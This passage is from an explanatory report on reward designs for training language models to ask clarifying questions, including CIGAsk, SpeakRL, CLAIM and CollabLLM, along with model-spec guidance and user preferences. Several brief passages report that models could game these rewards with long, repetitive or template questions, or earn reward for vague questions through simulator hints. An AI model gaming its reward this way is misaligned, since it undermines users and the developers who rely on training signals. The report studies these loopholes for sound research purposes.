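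A flat penalty for every turn can train a model to stop asking questions before it has learned to ask good ones. Early in training, its questions are often vague, so its answers may be no better with them than without. Any penalty then puts the attempts with questions below the group's average score, and training discourages them. Even a tiny penalty can do this, because GRPO divides the differences between scores by their spread within the group.

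### What the user's reply is worth

CIGAsk lets the model think privately, ask a clarifying question, or answer, with up to three questions per request. GPT-4o plays the user. It is given what the user meant, but it must not mention any figures and must push back on vague questions.

CIGAsk rewards the final answer, and adds a reward for each question called counterfactual information gain. A frozen copy of the model, which training doesn't change, estimates the probability of the right answer with the user's reply in the conversation and again with the reply deleted:

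information gain = log P(right answer, with the reply) − log P(right answer, without the reply)

Gains below −0.5 count as −0.5 and gains above 2 count as 2. The reward is 0.3 times the result.

Suppose the user who asks about the highest-paid football player follows the NFL, so the right answer is Joe Burrow. Without the user's reply, the frozen model gives that answer a 20 percent probability.

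| Clarifying question | User's reply | Probability of "Burrow" with the reply | Information gain | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soccer or American football? | American football. | 80% | 1.39 | 0.42 |
| Could you give me more context? | What do you need to know? | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Do you mean in the whole world? | Yes. | 5% | −1.39, raised to −0.5 | −0.15 |

The logarithm makes the reward depend on ratios. A reply that raised the probability from 2 to 8 percent would earn the same 0.42, even though the model would probably still give the wrong answer.

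CIGAsk rescales each information-gain reward against the rewards for the other questions the model asked in its attempts at the same request. The model therefore learns which of its questions work best, but these rewards do little to encourage it to ask one at all.

### Whether to ask at all

A second reward, the asymmetric ambiguity bonus, addresses whether the model should ask a question. It relies on training data labels that mark each request as ambiguous or clear.

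| Label | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

The model gets no bonus for not asking about a clear request, which biases it towards asking. Let a be the model's estimate of the probability that a request is labelled ambiguous. The expected reward is 0.3a − 0.3(1 − a) for asking and −0.3a for not asking, so asking has the higher expected reward when a is above one third. If not asking about a clear request also added 0.3, that threshold would rise to one half. GRPO's rescaling weakens the bias, because it shrinks large reward differences within a group and stretches small ones.

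### Results and needless questions

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, and tested it on PACIFIC's 1,952 evaluation requests. The last four rows of the table show what each reward contributes.

| Method | Answer score | Asked: ambiguous requests | Asked: clear requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to answer directly | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt to ask every time | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
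| Prompt to choose | 0.481 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| Reward for the answer only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Answer and information gain | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Answer and ambiguity bonus | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| All three (CIGAsk) | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

Most of the increase in asking comes from the ambiguity bonus. Information gain mainly improves the questions. Adding it to the bonus raised the answer score after a question from 0.700 to 0.768. The bonus also improves the questions, which failed about twice as often without it, usually because the model answered its own question or restated the request.

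CIGAsk asks a clarifying question on 26 percent of clear requests. Because only about 16 percent of PACIFIC's requests are ambiguous, about three in five of its questions there would be needless. In 1,000 such requests, it would ask for clarification on roughly 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones.

The base model makes a big difference to this. With Google's Gemma 2 9B and the same rewards, CIGAsk asked questions on 81.3 percent of ambiguous requests and only 3.1 percent of clear ones, so about one question in six would be needless. The Qwen model also asked less often on general knowledge tests it hadn't trained on, with questions on 5.6 percent of requests in one and 9.4 percent in another.

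CIGAsk also did well when retrained for two other datasets. On questions about a passage of text, it scored 0.724, compared with 0.638 for fine-tuning on examples. On open factual questions, most of them ambiguous, it gave exactly the right answer 51.1 percent of the time, up from 10.9 percent.

Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The PACIFIC score was 0.736 with no ambiguity bonus, 0.702 with a bonus of 0.1, 0.795 with 0.3 and 0.703 with 0.5. It is hard to see why a small bonus would be worse than none, so repeated runs might well change the order of the middle rows in the table.

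Two earlier methods used simpler training signals. STaR-GATE (2024) has a model practise asking questions, then trains it on the conversations that led to good answers. Action-based contrastive self-training (ACT, 2025) trains a model on preference pairs that contrast asking with answering.

### Scoring the question itself

Some developers reward the wording of a question instead of its result. In *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) had an AI judge score each question on qualities such as relevance, clarity and specificity. A second reward was based on the format of the reply, and the model received no reward for completing the user's task.

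Even so, after training the model completed 46.2 percent of simulated booking tasks, up from 25.6 percent, and the average conversation shrank from 8.1 to 5.8 turns. A model trained with direct preference optimisation on successful and failed conversations did about as well, at 45.7 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the training conversations, played the user and judged the questions, so the trained model may partly have learned to fit Claude's behaviour and judgements.

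SpeakRL also has no penalty for needless questions, and its format reward gives full marks only to replies that contain a question. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge the missing penalty and say a model could exploit it by asking long or repetitive questions.

A more detailed scoring scheme makes some of these tricks harder. For software tasks, *Asking What Matters* (2026) gives equal weight to whether a question is new, whether it differs from the others, whether the user could answer it, and whether it bears on the task. The paper includes the second test because a model can learn a template that fits any request.

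### Scoring what the question reveals

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI judge with a reward for information. The study trained a small model, called the clarifier, to work alongside an AI agent and decide when to question the user. The reward for a question was how much the exchange raised the probability that the clarifier assigned to a written statement of the user's goal. Not asking earned zero, and an irrelevant exchange can earn less than zero because it can make the goal harder to predict. The method can therefore discourage needless questions without labels showing which requests are ambiguous.

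| Clarifier | Success: shop tasks | Success: airline tasks | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 14.3% | 0 |
| Untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% | 4.2 |
| Trained with an AI judge | 18.3% | 8.0% | 2.9 |
| Trained with information gain | 18.3% | 17.3% | 1.3 |

The clarifier trained only on shop tasks, so the airline results show how well it worked on unfamiliar ones. But the tests included only 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, and the gain over using no clarifier was about two tasks in each set. The results across agents are better evidence, since the trained clarifier raised average success with all five the researchers tried, from 23.6 to 27.3 percent overall.

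Hints from the user simulator, which were probably a problem in the double-turn experiments, can also undermine this kind of reward by letting vague questions earn it. Deng and colleagues therefore used a simulator that reveals facts only in response to specific, relevant questions. *InfoPO* (2026) rewards questions for changing what an agent does next. It checks for a similar loophole, since a broad question may draw a long reply that changes the agent's next step without supplying the missing fact.

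Unlike CIGAsk, Deng and colleagues' method has the model being trained do the scoring. When Li and colleagues tried that with CIGAsk, its answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.607 and it asked clarifying questions about only 23 percent of ambiguous requests. They argue that the reward drifts as the model changes. Deng and colleagues did not see this problem, perhaps because they scored the user's goal instead of the answer.

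### Disagreement among models

CLAIM, from August 2026, needs neither a right answer nor a human label. Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, had five language models answer each request and grouped the answers by meaning. They then calculated the entropy of the groups, which is zero when all the answers agree and rises as they spread out:

entropy = −Σ p log p, where p is each group's share of the answers

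If three models answer Burrow and two answer Cristiano Ronaldo, the entropy is 0.67 with natural logarithms, which is above the 0.45 threshold for asking. A four-to-one split gives 0.50, so one differing answer out of five is enough to mark a request as unclear.

Models can disagree for reasons other than ambiguity, such as not knowing a fact, and they can all make the same assumption. If all five assume the user means the NFL, the entropy is zero and the soccer fan's reading is missed. CLAIM partly addresses these problems by asking another model whether the request lacks essential information, and a further model settles any conflict between the two signals. When a question seems necessary, a language model writes three candidates, a simulated user answers them, and CLAIM keeps the one that reduces the entropy most.

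Yang and colleagues used about 10,000 examples made this way to train an 8-billion-parameter model. On CLAMBER, a test of open-ended requests, the model correctly decided whether to ask a question 65.2 percent of the time. A version fine-tuned on labels from entropy alone was correct 48.6 percent of the time, and one fine-tuned on the combined labels was correct 62.0 percent of the time. Experts and general users mostly preferred the final model's replies to those of smaller models, and comparisons with larger models produced more ties. But they compared single replies without having the conversation, so their judgments, like ordinary preference labels, don't reflect how the conversation would have gone after the reply.

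### Estimating the value of later turns

CollabLLM, the method by Wu and colleagues that an earlier section introduced through a coding example, scores a reply by simulating the next few turns. The reward for the whole conversation is

task success − length charge + an AI judge's rating of how interactive it was

The length penalty grows with the amount of text the user reads and writes, up to a maximum of 1. It discourages questions less than a flat penalty per turn would, because a short question can incur a smaller penalty than a long answer to the wrong request.

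Wu and colleagues trained a Llama model on coding conversations, then tested it on questions about passages of text. After training, the model asked for clarification on 52.8 percent of ambiguous questions, up from 16.3 percent. But it also asked for clarification on 27.7 percent of clear questions, up from 9.6 percent. The reward for interactivity may have contributed to the increase on clear questions, since a clarifying question can make a conversation more interactive even when the user doesn't need it.

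CollabLLM still saved real users time. In the study of 201 people writing documents, its users finished 10.4 percent faster than those with the ordinary model and 15.6 percent faster than those with a model instructed to ask questions. One user of the instructed model complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over", but one CollabLLM user also had to repeat information.

### Patient users and real ones

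The methods above make different assumptions about what training can know and how much a question bothers the user.

| Method | What training must know in advance | Charge for asking |
|---|---|---|
| CIGAsk | The right answer, the user's meaning and an ambiguity label | 0.3 if the request is labelled clear |
| SpeakRL | Which conversations need a question | None |
| Deng and colleagues' clarifier | The user's goal | None |
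| CLAIM | Nothing from people | None |
| CollabLLM | The user's goal and a model solution | Depends on length |

All of them also use a language model to simulate the user, and its quality affects what the assistant learns, because a good question earns a poor reward when the simulated user answers it wrongly. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a much smaller simulator, the share of ambiguous requests that CIGAsk asked about fell from 87.3 to 46.2 percent. They checked eight conversations by hand, and the small simulator's reply matched the user's meaning in only one. For instance, when the assistant asked which expense the user meant, the simulator named research and development instead of selling and administrative costs.

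A fluent user simulator can make training look more effective than it is. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained one assistant with a language model playing the user and another with a simulator fine-tuned on what real people had typed to chatbots. With the role-playing simulator, the first assistant's score from AI judges rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But when 283 people used the assistants for writing tasks, they preferred the first assistant's replies to those of the untrained version only 50.6 percent of the time. They preferred the second assistant's replies to the untrained version's 58.1 percent of the time.

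Suh and colleagues rewarded good replies in general, so their result isn't specifically about clarifying questions. Still, the role-playing simulator tended to be predictable and cooperative, like the simulated users in the double-turn experiments.

Incomplete answers cause a related problem. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced nearly 40 percent of the sentences in a simulated user's replies with the word "inaudible". An agent trained on complete replies completed 85.5 percent of its booking tasks when replies were complete and 74.6 percent when they weren't. Training on incomplete replies didn't help, as the agent still completed only 74.8 percent of tasks when replies were incomplete. Telling agents that replies might be incomplete made them ask five times as often after a gap but changed their success rate by less than two percentage points.

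Bao and colleagues got better results by identifying which turns had been useful. They had the agent write down what it needed, what was missing and how it was trying to find out. Training then compared what different attempts did next from the same situation, instead of giving every turn in an attempt the same credit. The success rate with incomplete replies rose to 81.5 percent, but the gain is only slightly larger than the spread between repeated runs of one set-up, and this agent also had some extra fine-tuning at the start.

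These results are relevant to why annotators disagree, because one annotator may imagine a user who promptly replies "American football" and another a user who sends half an answer or none. Training with a simulated user that answers questions patiently builds the first annotator's assumption into the reward. An assistant trained this way may ask sensible questions and still annoy the users the second annotator imagined.

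### When there is no right answer yet

Some users don't know what they want until someone asks. In *Let Me Clarify*, Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) had 32 people describe what they valued in an essay, such as originality or a strong voice. A system called Attrify asked them questions and turned their descriptions into measures that a computer could apply. The estimated number of ways to read a description rose 85 times between consecutive answers and fell 89 times, although the researchers had expected clarification to narrow the range of meanings.

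Questions that increased ambiguity could still be useful. One participant started with "strong reasoning", then added requirements for evidence, credible sources and a way of combining findings, each open to interpretation. A reward for reducing uncertainty could penalise the questions that led to these requirements, even if the participant found them useful. CIGAsk's reward doesn't apply here because it requires a right answer that exists before the question is asked.

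Participants had mixed reactions to the questions. One said that a question "made me carefully search within me", while another said that Attrify got stuck on a point that didn't interest them. When asked which system they would use again, 12 people chose Attrify, 16 chose an ordinary language model and four had no preference. These choices are weak evidence of how much people like being asked questions, because both systems asked them and 20 of the 28 people with a preference chose the system they had used second.

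### One label and one penalty for everyone

CIGAsk's ambiguity label hides disagreement much as a majority vote on a preference pair does. Suppose two of five annotators call the football request ambiguous. The majority label is "clear", so asking scores 0.3 less than not asking. If training averaged the bonus over all five labels, asking would score slightly higher than not asking (−0.06 versus −0.12).

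Li and colleagues warn that the trained model may treat groups of users unevenly if some groups phrase requests differently from the people who wrote the labels. They suggest replacing the labels with an estimate based on how much a model's own answers vary. This would reduce annotation work but have the same weakness as CLAIM's entropy.

The penalties are also the same for everyone, although people differ in how much they mind a question. CIGAsk penalizes a needless question by 0.3 for every user. Deng and colleagues train their clarifier without a penalty, so any question expected to help at all is worth asking.

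Li and colleagues advise developers to adjust the size of the bonus for their own users. This could suit the average user of a medical assistant or a coding tool, but everyone using the same product would still get the same compromise. Berant and colleagues' steerable method instead gives the model the penalty for asking as an input, so one trained model can ask some users questions more readily than others.

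## Can guidelines, mixed replies or personal settings reduce the disagreement?

Guidelines, mixed replies and personal settings can each reduce some of the disagreement. Guidelines can help annotators agree with one another, but that doesn't show whether users would agree with them. A mixed reply can suit both people who want an answer and people who want a question, as long as it is short, the user notices the question and a wrong first answer does little harm. Personal settings can let users who dislike questions avoid them, but developers still need a default for everyone else, and assistants have shown little ability to learn such preferences over many conversations.

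### What developers tell their assistants

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how its models should behave. In 2024, one of its defaults was "Ask clarifying questions when necessary", according to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. By February 2025, the wording was "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", according to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

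The 2025 wording lets the assistant answer and say what it assumed instead of asking. It also seems to allow more questions, since a question can be appropriate without being necessary. But two annotators who disagree about the football request could each cite either version in support, because one would call "Do you mean soccer or American football?" appropriate and the other wouldn't.

In the same version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". To avoid this, the assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask questions "as appropriate". Almost any annotator would want the assistant to ask before deleting files, so the example doesn't help much with closer cases.

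Anthropic relies more openly on judgment. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) tells Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation of a request, and not to read it too literally or too liberally. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several words, while someone who asks for better flow in an essay probably doesn't want its content changed. The document also tells Claude not to assume too much about what a user "really" wants, and to ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity".

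Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgment to rules, though they accept that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify. They argue that rules can't anticipate every situation, and that training on a narrow rule may change a model's behaviour more broadly. They suggest that a rule always to recommend professional help when discussing emotions could teach Claude to care more about protecting itself than about the person. A rule to ask a clarifying question whenever a request is unclear might similarly teach a model to use questions to avoid blame for wrong answers.

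OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models need to understand people's intentions so they can use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a model that gets an ambiguous question should now cover all the possibilities if it can, and ask for clarification as needed. This appears to favour answers that address several interpretations.

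| Guideline | What the assistant should do | What it leaves annotators to decide |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Ask "when necessary" | What counts as necessary |
| OpenAI, February 2025 | State assumptions and ask "when appropriate" | Whether stating an assumption is enough |
| Anthropic, January 2026 | Ask in cases of "genuine ambiguity" | Which ambiguities are genuine |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | Cover every possibility if it can, and ask as needed | How long a reply can get before a question is better |

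In the decision model's terms, Anthropic's wording is mainly about p, the chance that the assistant's guess is right. It gives no number for p, and the sentence about asking doesn't mention c, how much a question bothers the user. Two annotators could agree that the football request is ambiguous and still disagree about whether anyone wants to be asked.

Worked examples could narrow these gaps if they covered close calls. Mowshowitz criticises many of the new Spec's examples for having obvious answers, which leaves models without guidance on difficult cases. A useful example for clarifying questions would present a request where the assistant is 70 percent sure what the user wants and a mistake is easy to correct, then explain why it should or shouldn't ask.

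These documents also describe only intended behavior. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, points out that OpenAI says its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, so how closely they follow it will become clear only in use.

### Agreement with a rule

Developers give annotators separate instructions, which can be more specific. For instance, OpenAI told InstructGPT's contractors that "football" shouldn't mean American football, and partway through HelpSteer2, Nvidia clarified how to judge replies to unclear requests. Such instructions can raise agreement considerably, even if they don't match what users want.

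Suppose annotators are evenly split between the direct answer about football and the clarifying question, so any two agree half the time. If the developer then adds a rule to prefer the question whenever a word has two common meanings, and 95 percent of annotators follow it, two annotators will agree 90.5 percent of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). In the earlier illustration, where 15 percent of a dataset's pairs compare a question with an answer, overall agreement would rise from 71 to 77 percent and kappa from 0.43 to 0.55.

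The opposite rule, to prefer the direct answer whenever one meaning is more likely, would raise agreement just as much if 95 percent of annotators followed it. If 60 of every 100 users would rather have the direct answer, labels made under this rule match what most users want, while labels made under the other rule match only a minority. The developer can't tell from the agreement figures which rule is better for users.

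The rule also changes what the reward model learns, even though the annotators' own preferences may not have changed. If the labels are evenly split, the best fit gives the two replies equal rewards. If 95 percent of them favour the question, the best fit rewards it about 2.9 more than the other reply, and training will push the assistant firmly towards asking.

Repeat ratings wouldn't reveal the problem either, because people who consistently apply a rule will repeat their choices. A developer could instead have some annotators judge the pairs before they see the rule, and ask people who wrote similar requests which reply they wanted. The labels should move closer to the users' choices if the rule mostly settles confusion, such as whether a question counts as a refusal, but may move further away if it overrides preferences.

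A rule can still be worth having even if some users dislike it. In the October 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) argues that a model behaves more predictably with written defaults than when it works everything out from general principles each time. Its example is a request for code, where the assistant could explain its work or just supply code that runs. OpenAI acknowledges that its defaults won't suit every user. But a user who knows that an assistant always states its assumptions can at least learn to look for them.

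Rules can also settle particular ambiguities in advance. When it is unclear whether a user has changed the subject, OpenAI tells the assistant to lean towards assuming that the earlier conversation is still relevant. After several messages about the NFL, an annotator applying that rule would have a clear reason to accept Burrow without a clarifying question. The rule doesn't help with a request that opens a conversation.

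### Answering first and then asking

A mixed reply gives the user both an answer and a question. For example, "Assuming you mean the NFL, it's Joe Burrow, at $55 million a year. Or did you mean soccer?" answers NFL fans immediately and makes it easy for soccer fans to correct the assumption.

The decision model can be extended to cover this. Let e be the bother of reading the extra text, and n the chance that a user who got the wrong answer notices the question and replies to it. The average cost of a mixed reply is then

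e + (1 − p) × (n × c + (1 − n) × r)

Users who got the right answer lose only e. Those who got the wrong one also lose c if they respond to the question, or r if they miss it and have to correct the mistake later. With p at 0.7 and r at 0.5, as before, users lose 0.15 on average from a direct answer. One person loses 0.1 from a question on its own, and the other loses 0.2.

The table shows each person's best option once a mixed reply is available. In the starting case, e is 0.02 and everyone notices the question. The values are illustrative.

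| Case | Person with c = 0.1 | Person with c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | Mixed reply (0.05) | Mixed reply (0.08) |
| Only half notice the question | Question alone (0.10) | Mixed reply (0.125) |
| The extra text is tiresome (e = 0.1) | Question alone (0.10) | Direct answer (0.15) |
| Half notice, and a mistake costs more (r = 2) | Question alone (0.10) | Question alone (0.20) |

In the starting case, the mixed reply removes the disagreement because both people prefer it to either alternative. The disagreement returns if half the users miss the question or the reply becomes tiresome to read. When a mistake is serious and users may miss the question, both people want the assistant to ask before it answers.

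Missed questions are a problem when replies are long. In one round of health interviews by Sayres and colleagues, most participants never directly answered the questions that came with long replies. Someone who stops after the first paragraph of an 800-word answer won't see a question in its last line. Stating the assumption at the start would help, since a soccer fan who reads "Assuming you mean the NFL" knows immediately that the answer doesn't apply.

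The formula also assumes that a user who misses the question will eventually discover the mistake. A user who never discovers it could put the wrong player in an article or follow the wrong advice about a medicine. People may also stay with the assistant's first interpretation because they have already started working with it. Someone who asked for a business plan and got one for a shop may edit that plan instead of explaining that they wanted to sell online.

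For an agent that takes actions, a provisional answer can be worse than a question. If the agent empties the desktop and then asks whether the user wanted to keep any files, the question comes too late. The agent could instead list what it plans to delete and ask for approval, so the user still sees how it interpreted the request, but before anything is deleted.

Mixed replies might not raise measured agreement among annotators, even if they suit more users. A direct answer naming Burrow and a mixed reply naming Burrow differ by one sentence, so many annotators will have only a slight preference between them. Slight preferences are often inconsistent, so kappa could stay low. But fewer annotators should feel strongly, and a pair counts as diverging only if it has at least one significant preference, so the number of diverging pairs would fall, an improvement that a developer might miss by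 tracking only kappa.

### Listing the interpretations

An answer that covers several interpretations removes the need for a second turn. It works well for the football request if the sport is the only thing in doubt, because one extra sentence is enough to cover both sports. If each additional interpretation the user has to read carries a penalty of 0.03, the two-sport answer has a total penalty of 0.03, which is lower than the mixed reply's penalty for either person.

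The number of possible interpretations grows quickly, though. Two possibilities each for the sport, the year and whether pay includes endorsements make eight combinations. Reading answers to all eight imposes a burden of 0.21, which is more than a question would bother either person. The assistant would do better to give one figure for each sport and state what it assumed about the year and endorsements.

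The earlier test with crowd workers fits this, since the workers unanimously preferred the list only when it had three or fewer readings. Neither that test nor the AI judges' scores for lists and questions covered mixed replies. No published experiment appears to have shown the same people all four kinds of reply to the same requests.

A list also suits facts better than longer work. Giving two salaries takes two sentences, but covering two readings of a request for a wedding speech means writing two speeches. The assistant could instead describe each version in a line and ask which to write, which is a clarifying question with options. The new Spec's instruction to cover every possibility where the assistant can would still leave annotators to judge when that becomes excessive.

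### Settings for different users

If people differ mainly in how much a question bothers them, an assistant could ask some users more readily than others. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) described a simple version of this, a setting called "interactive". It was on by default, which gave the assistant a chatty style with clarifying questions, but a developer could turn it off to get only the requested content. Because the setting also controlled tone and formatting, a developer who wanted plain text with clarifying questions had to add separate instructions.

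OpenAI's current approach leaves more to each user. The October 2026 Spec drops most of the rules about style, and Cornelißen reports that style should now follow users' preferences more closely. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the remaining rules are defaults that users and developers can change. The February 2025 rule on clarifying questions was already a "guideline", the weakest kind of default. OpenAI explained in October 2025 that a user can override a guideline without explicitly asking, for example through context or past conversations.

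Preferences may vary more than an on-off setting can cover. *LikeBench* (Rahman, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests how well assistants adapt to people, using 50 simulated users with detailed personalities and conversational styles. Each user has one of six attitudes to clarifying questions.

| Attitude | What the simulated user likes |
|---|---|
| No questions | As few questions as possible, with exceptions for high ambiguity |
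| One targeted | A single precise question at the start when the request is unclear enough |
| Mini Socratic | Two or three quick questions |
| Assume and proceed | Stated assumptions and no interruption |
| Answer, then question | A best guess followed by exactly one question |
| Batch questions | Any necessary questions together in a numbered list |

A language model generated these attitudes and the researchers edited them, so they don't show how common each one is among real people. But they show how a question that pleases one user could irritate another who also likes questions. For example, someone who wants one precise question might dislike a numbered list of four, while someone who wants all the questions at once would find it annoying to get them over four turns.

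Even the "no questions" user accepts some questions, so a useful setting would record how much questions bother someone. The assistant would then weigh that against its own uncertainty and how serious a mistake would be. The steerable method by Berant and colleagues could use such a setting directly.

### How well do assistants adapt?

Rahman and colleagues had each assistant talk to every simulated user in ten sessions of five turns. The assistants couldn't see the users' profiles, so they had to work out each user's preferences from the conversation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which played the users, scored every reply from 1 to 5 on up to seven qualities, including humour, formality and length. LikeBench has no score for how well the assistant's questions suited the user, though an assistant that kept questioning a "no questions" user might lose points on other qualities.

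| Assistant | Average score | Fit of reply length | Average change per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.94 | 3.49 | +0.0001 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.83 | 3.95 | −0.0012 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3.67 | 3.65 | −0.0035 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.39 | 3.78 | −0.0225 |
| Qwen3 235B | 2.87 | 2.31 | −0.0100 |

On average, none of the assistants improved noticeably over the ten sessions. All five improved during the first three sessions and then declined up to the sixth. The later sessions were designed to be harder, with more distractions and references to earlier conversations, so the assistants may have learned about the users even though their scores stayed flat.

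GPT-5 had the highest average score but ranked fourth for length. Rahman and colleagues found that it often gave long, thorough answers to users who wanted short ones. Mixed and multi-interpretation replies also add text, so they could bother the same users.

Remembering facts about a user didn't guarantee better replies. Qwen3 correctly recalled an average of 43 facts per user and DeepSeek R1 only 17, yet R1's average score was 28 percent higher. An assistant could remember that a user dislikes questions and still ask one.

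The researchers also had each assistant write a short summary of the user's preferences and update it after every turn. This raised GPT-5's average from 3.94 to 4.06 and Claude Sonnet 4's from 3.83 to 3.91, but didn't help the other three. These gains are small, and the scores come from a simulated user. The researchers checked the scores by reading conversations for only five of the 50 profiles. Newer assistants may adapt better.

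### Learning from ignored questions

An assistant could learn how much someone minds questions from how often they answer them. Suppose it starts by assuming that a new user is equally likely to have a c of 0.1 or 0.2, and that people with a c of 0.1 answer 90 percent of questions while people with a c of 0.2 answer 50 percent. If the user ignores two questions in a row, the chance that their c is 0.2 rises from 50 to 96 percent.

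That inference goes wrong if the user never saw the questions. If people of both kinds overlook half of them, two ignored questions raise the chance to only 65 percent, and it would take about ten in a row to reach 96 percent. An assistant that wrongly treats every ignored question as a sign of annoyance will soon stop asking, and may then never receive the answers that would correct its mistake.

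A direct instruction such as "stop asking and just answer" is much clearer, but it may apply only to the current task. Someone might say it while fixing a small bug and still want questions before the assistant books a flight. Mowshowitz reports that under the new Model Spec, models should adjust to a user's history without overgeneralising from it or overriding the details of the current request.

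Some of this variation comes from how much a mistake matters (r), so it needs no separate setting. An assistant that stores the person's c and estimates r for each request would ask a clarifying question about the flight but not about the bug.

But c changes too. The same person may welcome questions at a desk and hate them while driving, or want several about a holiday and none about a recipe. There was a hint of this in the final health study by Sayres and colleagues, where conversations with the asking assistant were longer only when they were about the causes of symptoms. An assistant that learned a separate c for each kind of task would have much less evidence for each one. It could start from the user's overall average and move away from it only as evidence accumulated.

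Settings could also improve annotators' labels. A developer could tell annotators that the user is at a desk, follows soccer and likes a best guess followed by one question, and then ask which reply suits that person. Annotators would no longer have to imagine how much the user minds questions, and the reward model could learn different preferences for different users instead of averaging them. But the developer would still have to decide how readily the assistant should ask clarifying questions when a new user has no settings or history.
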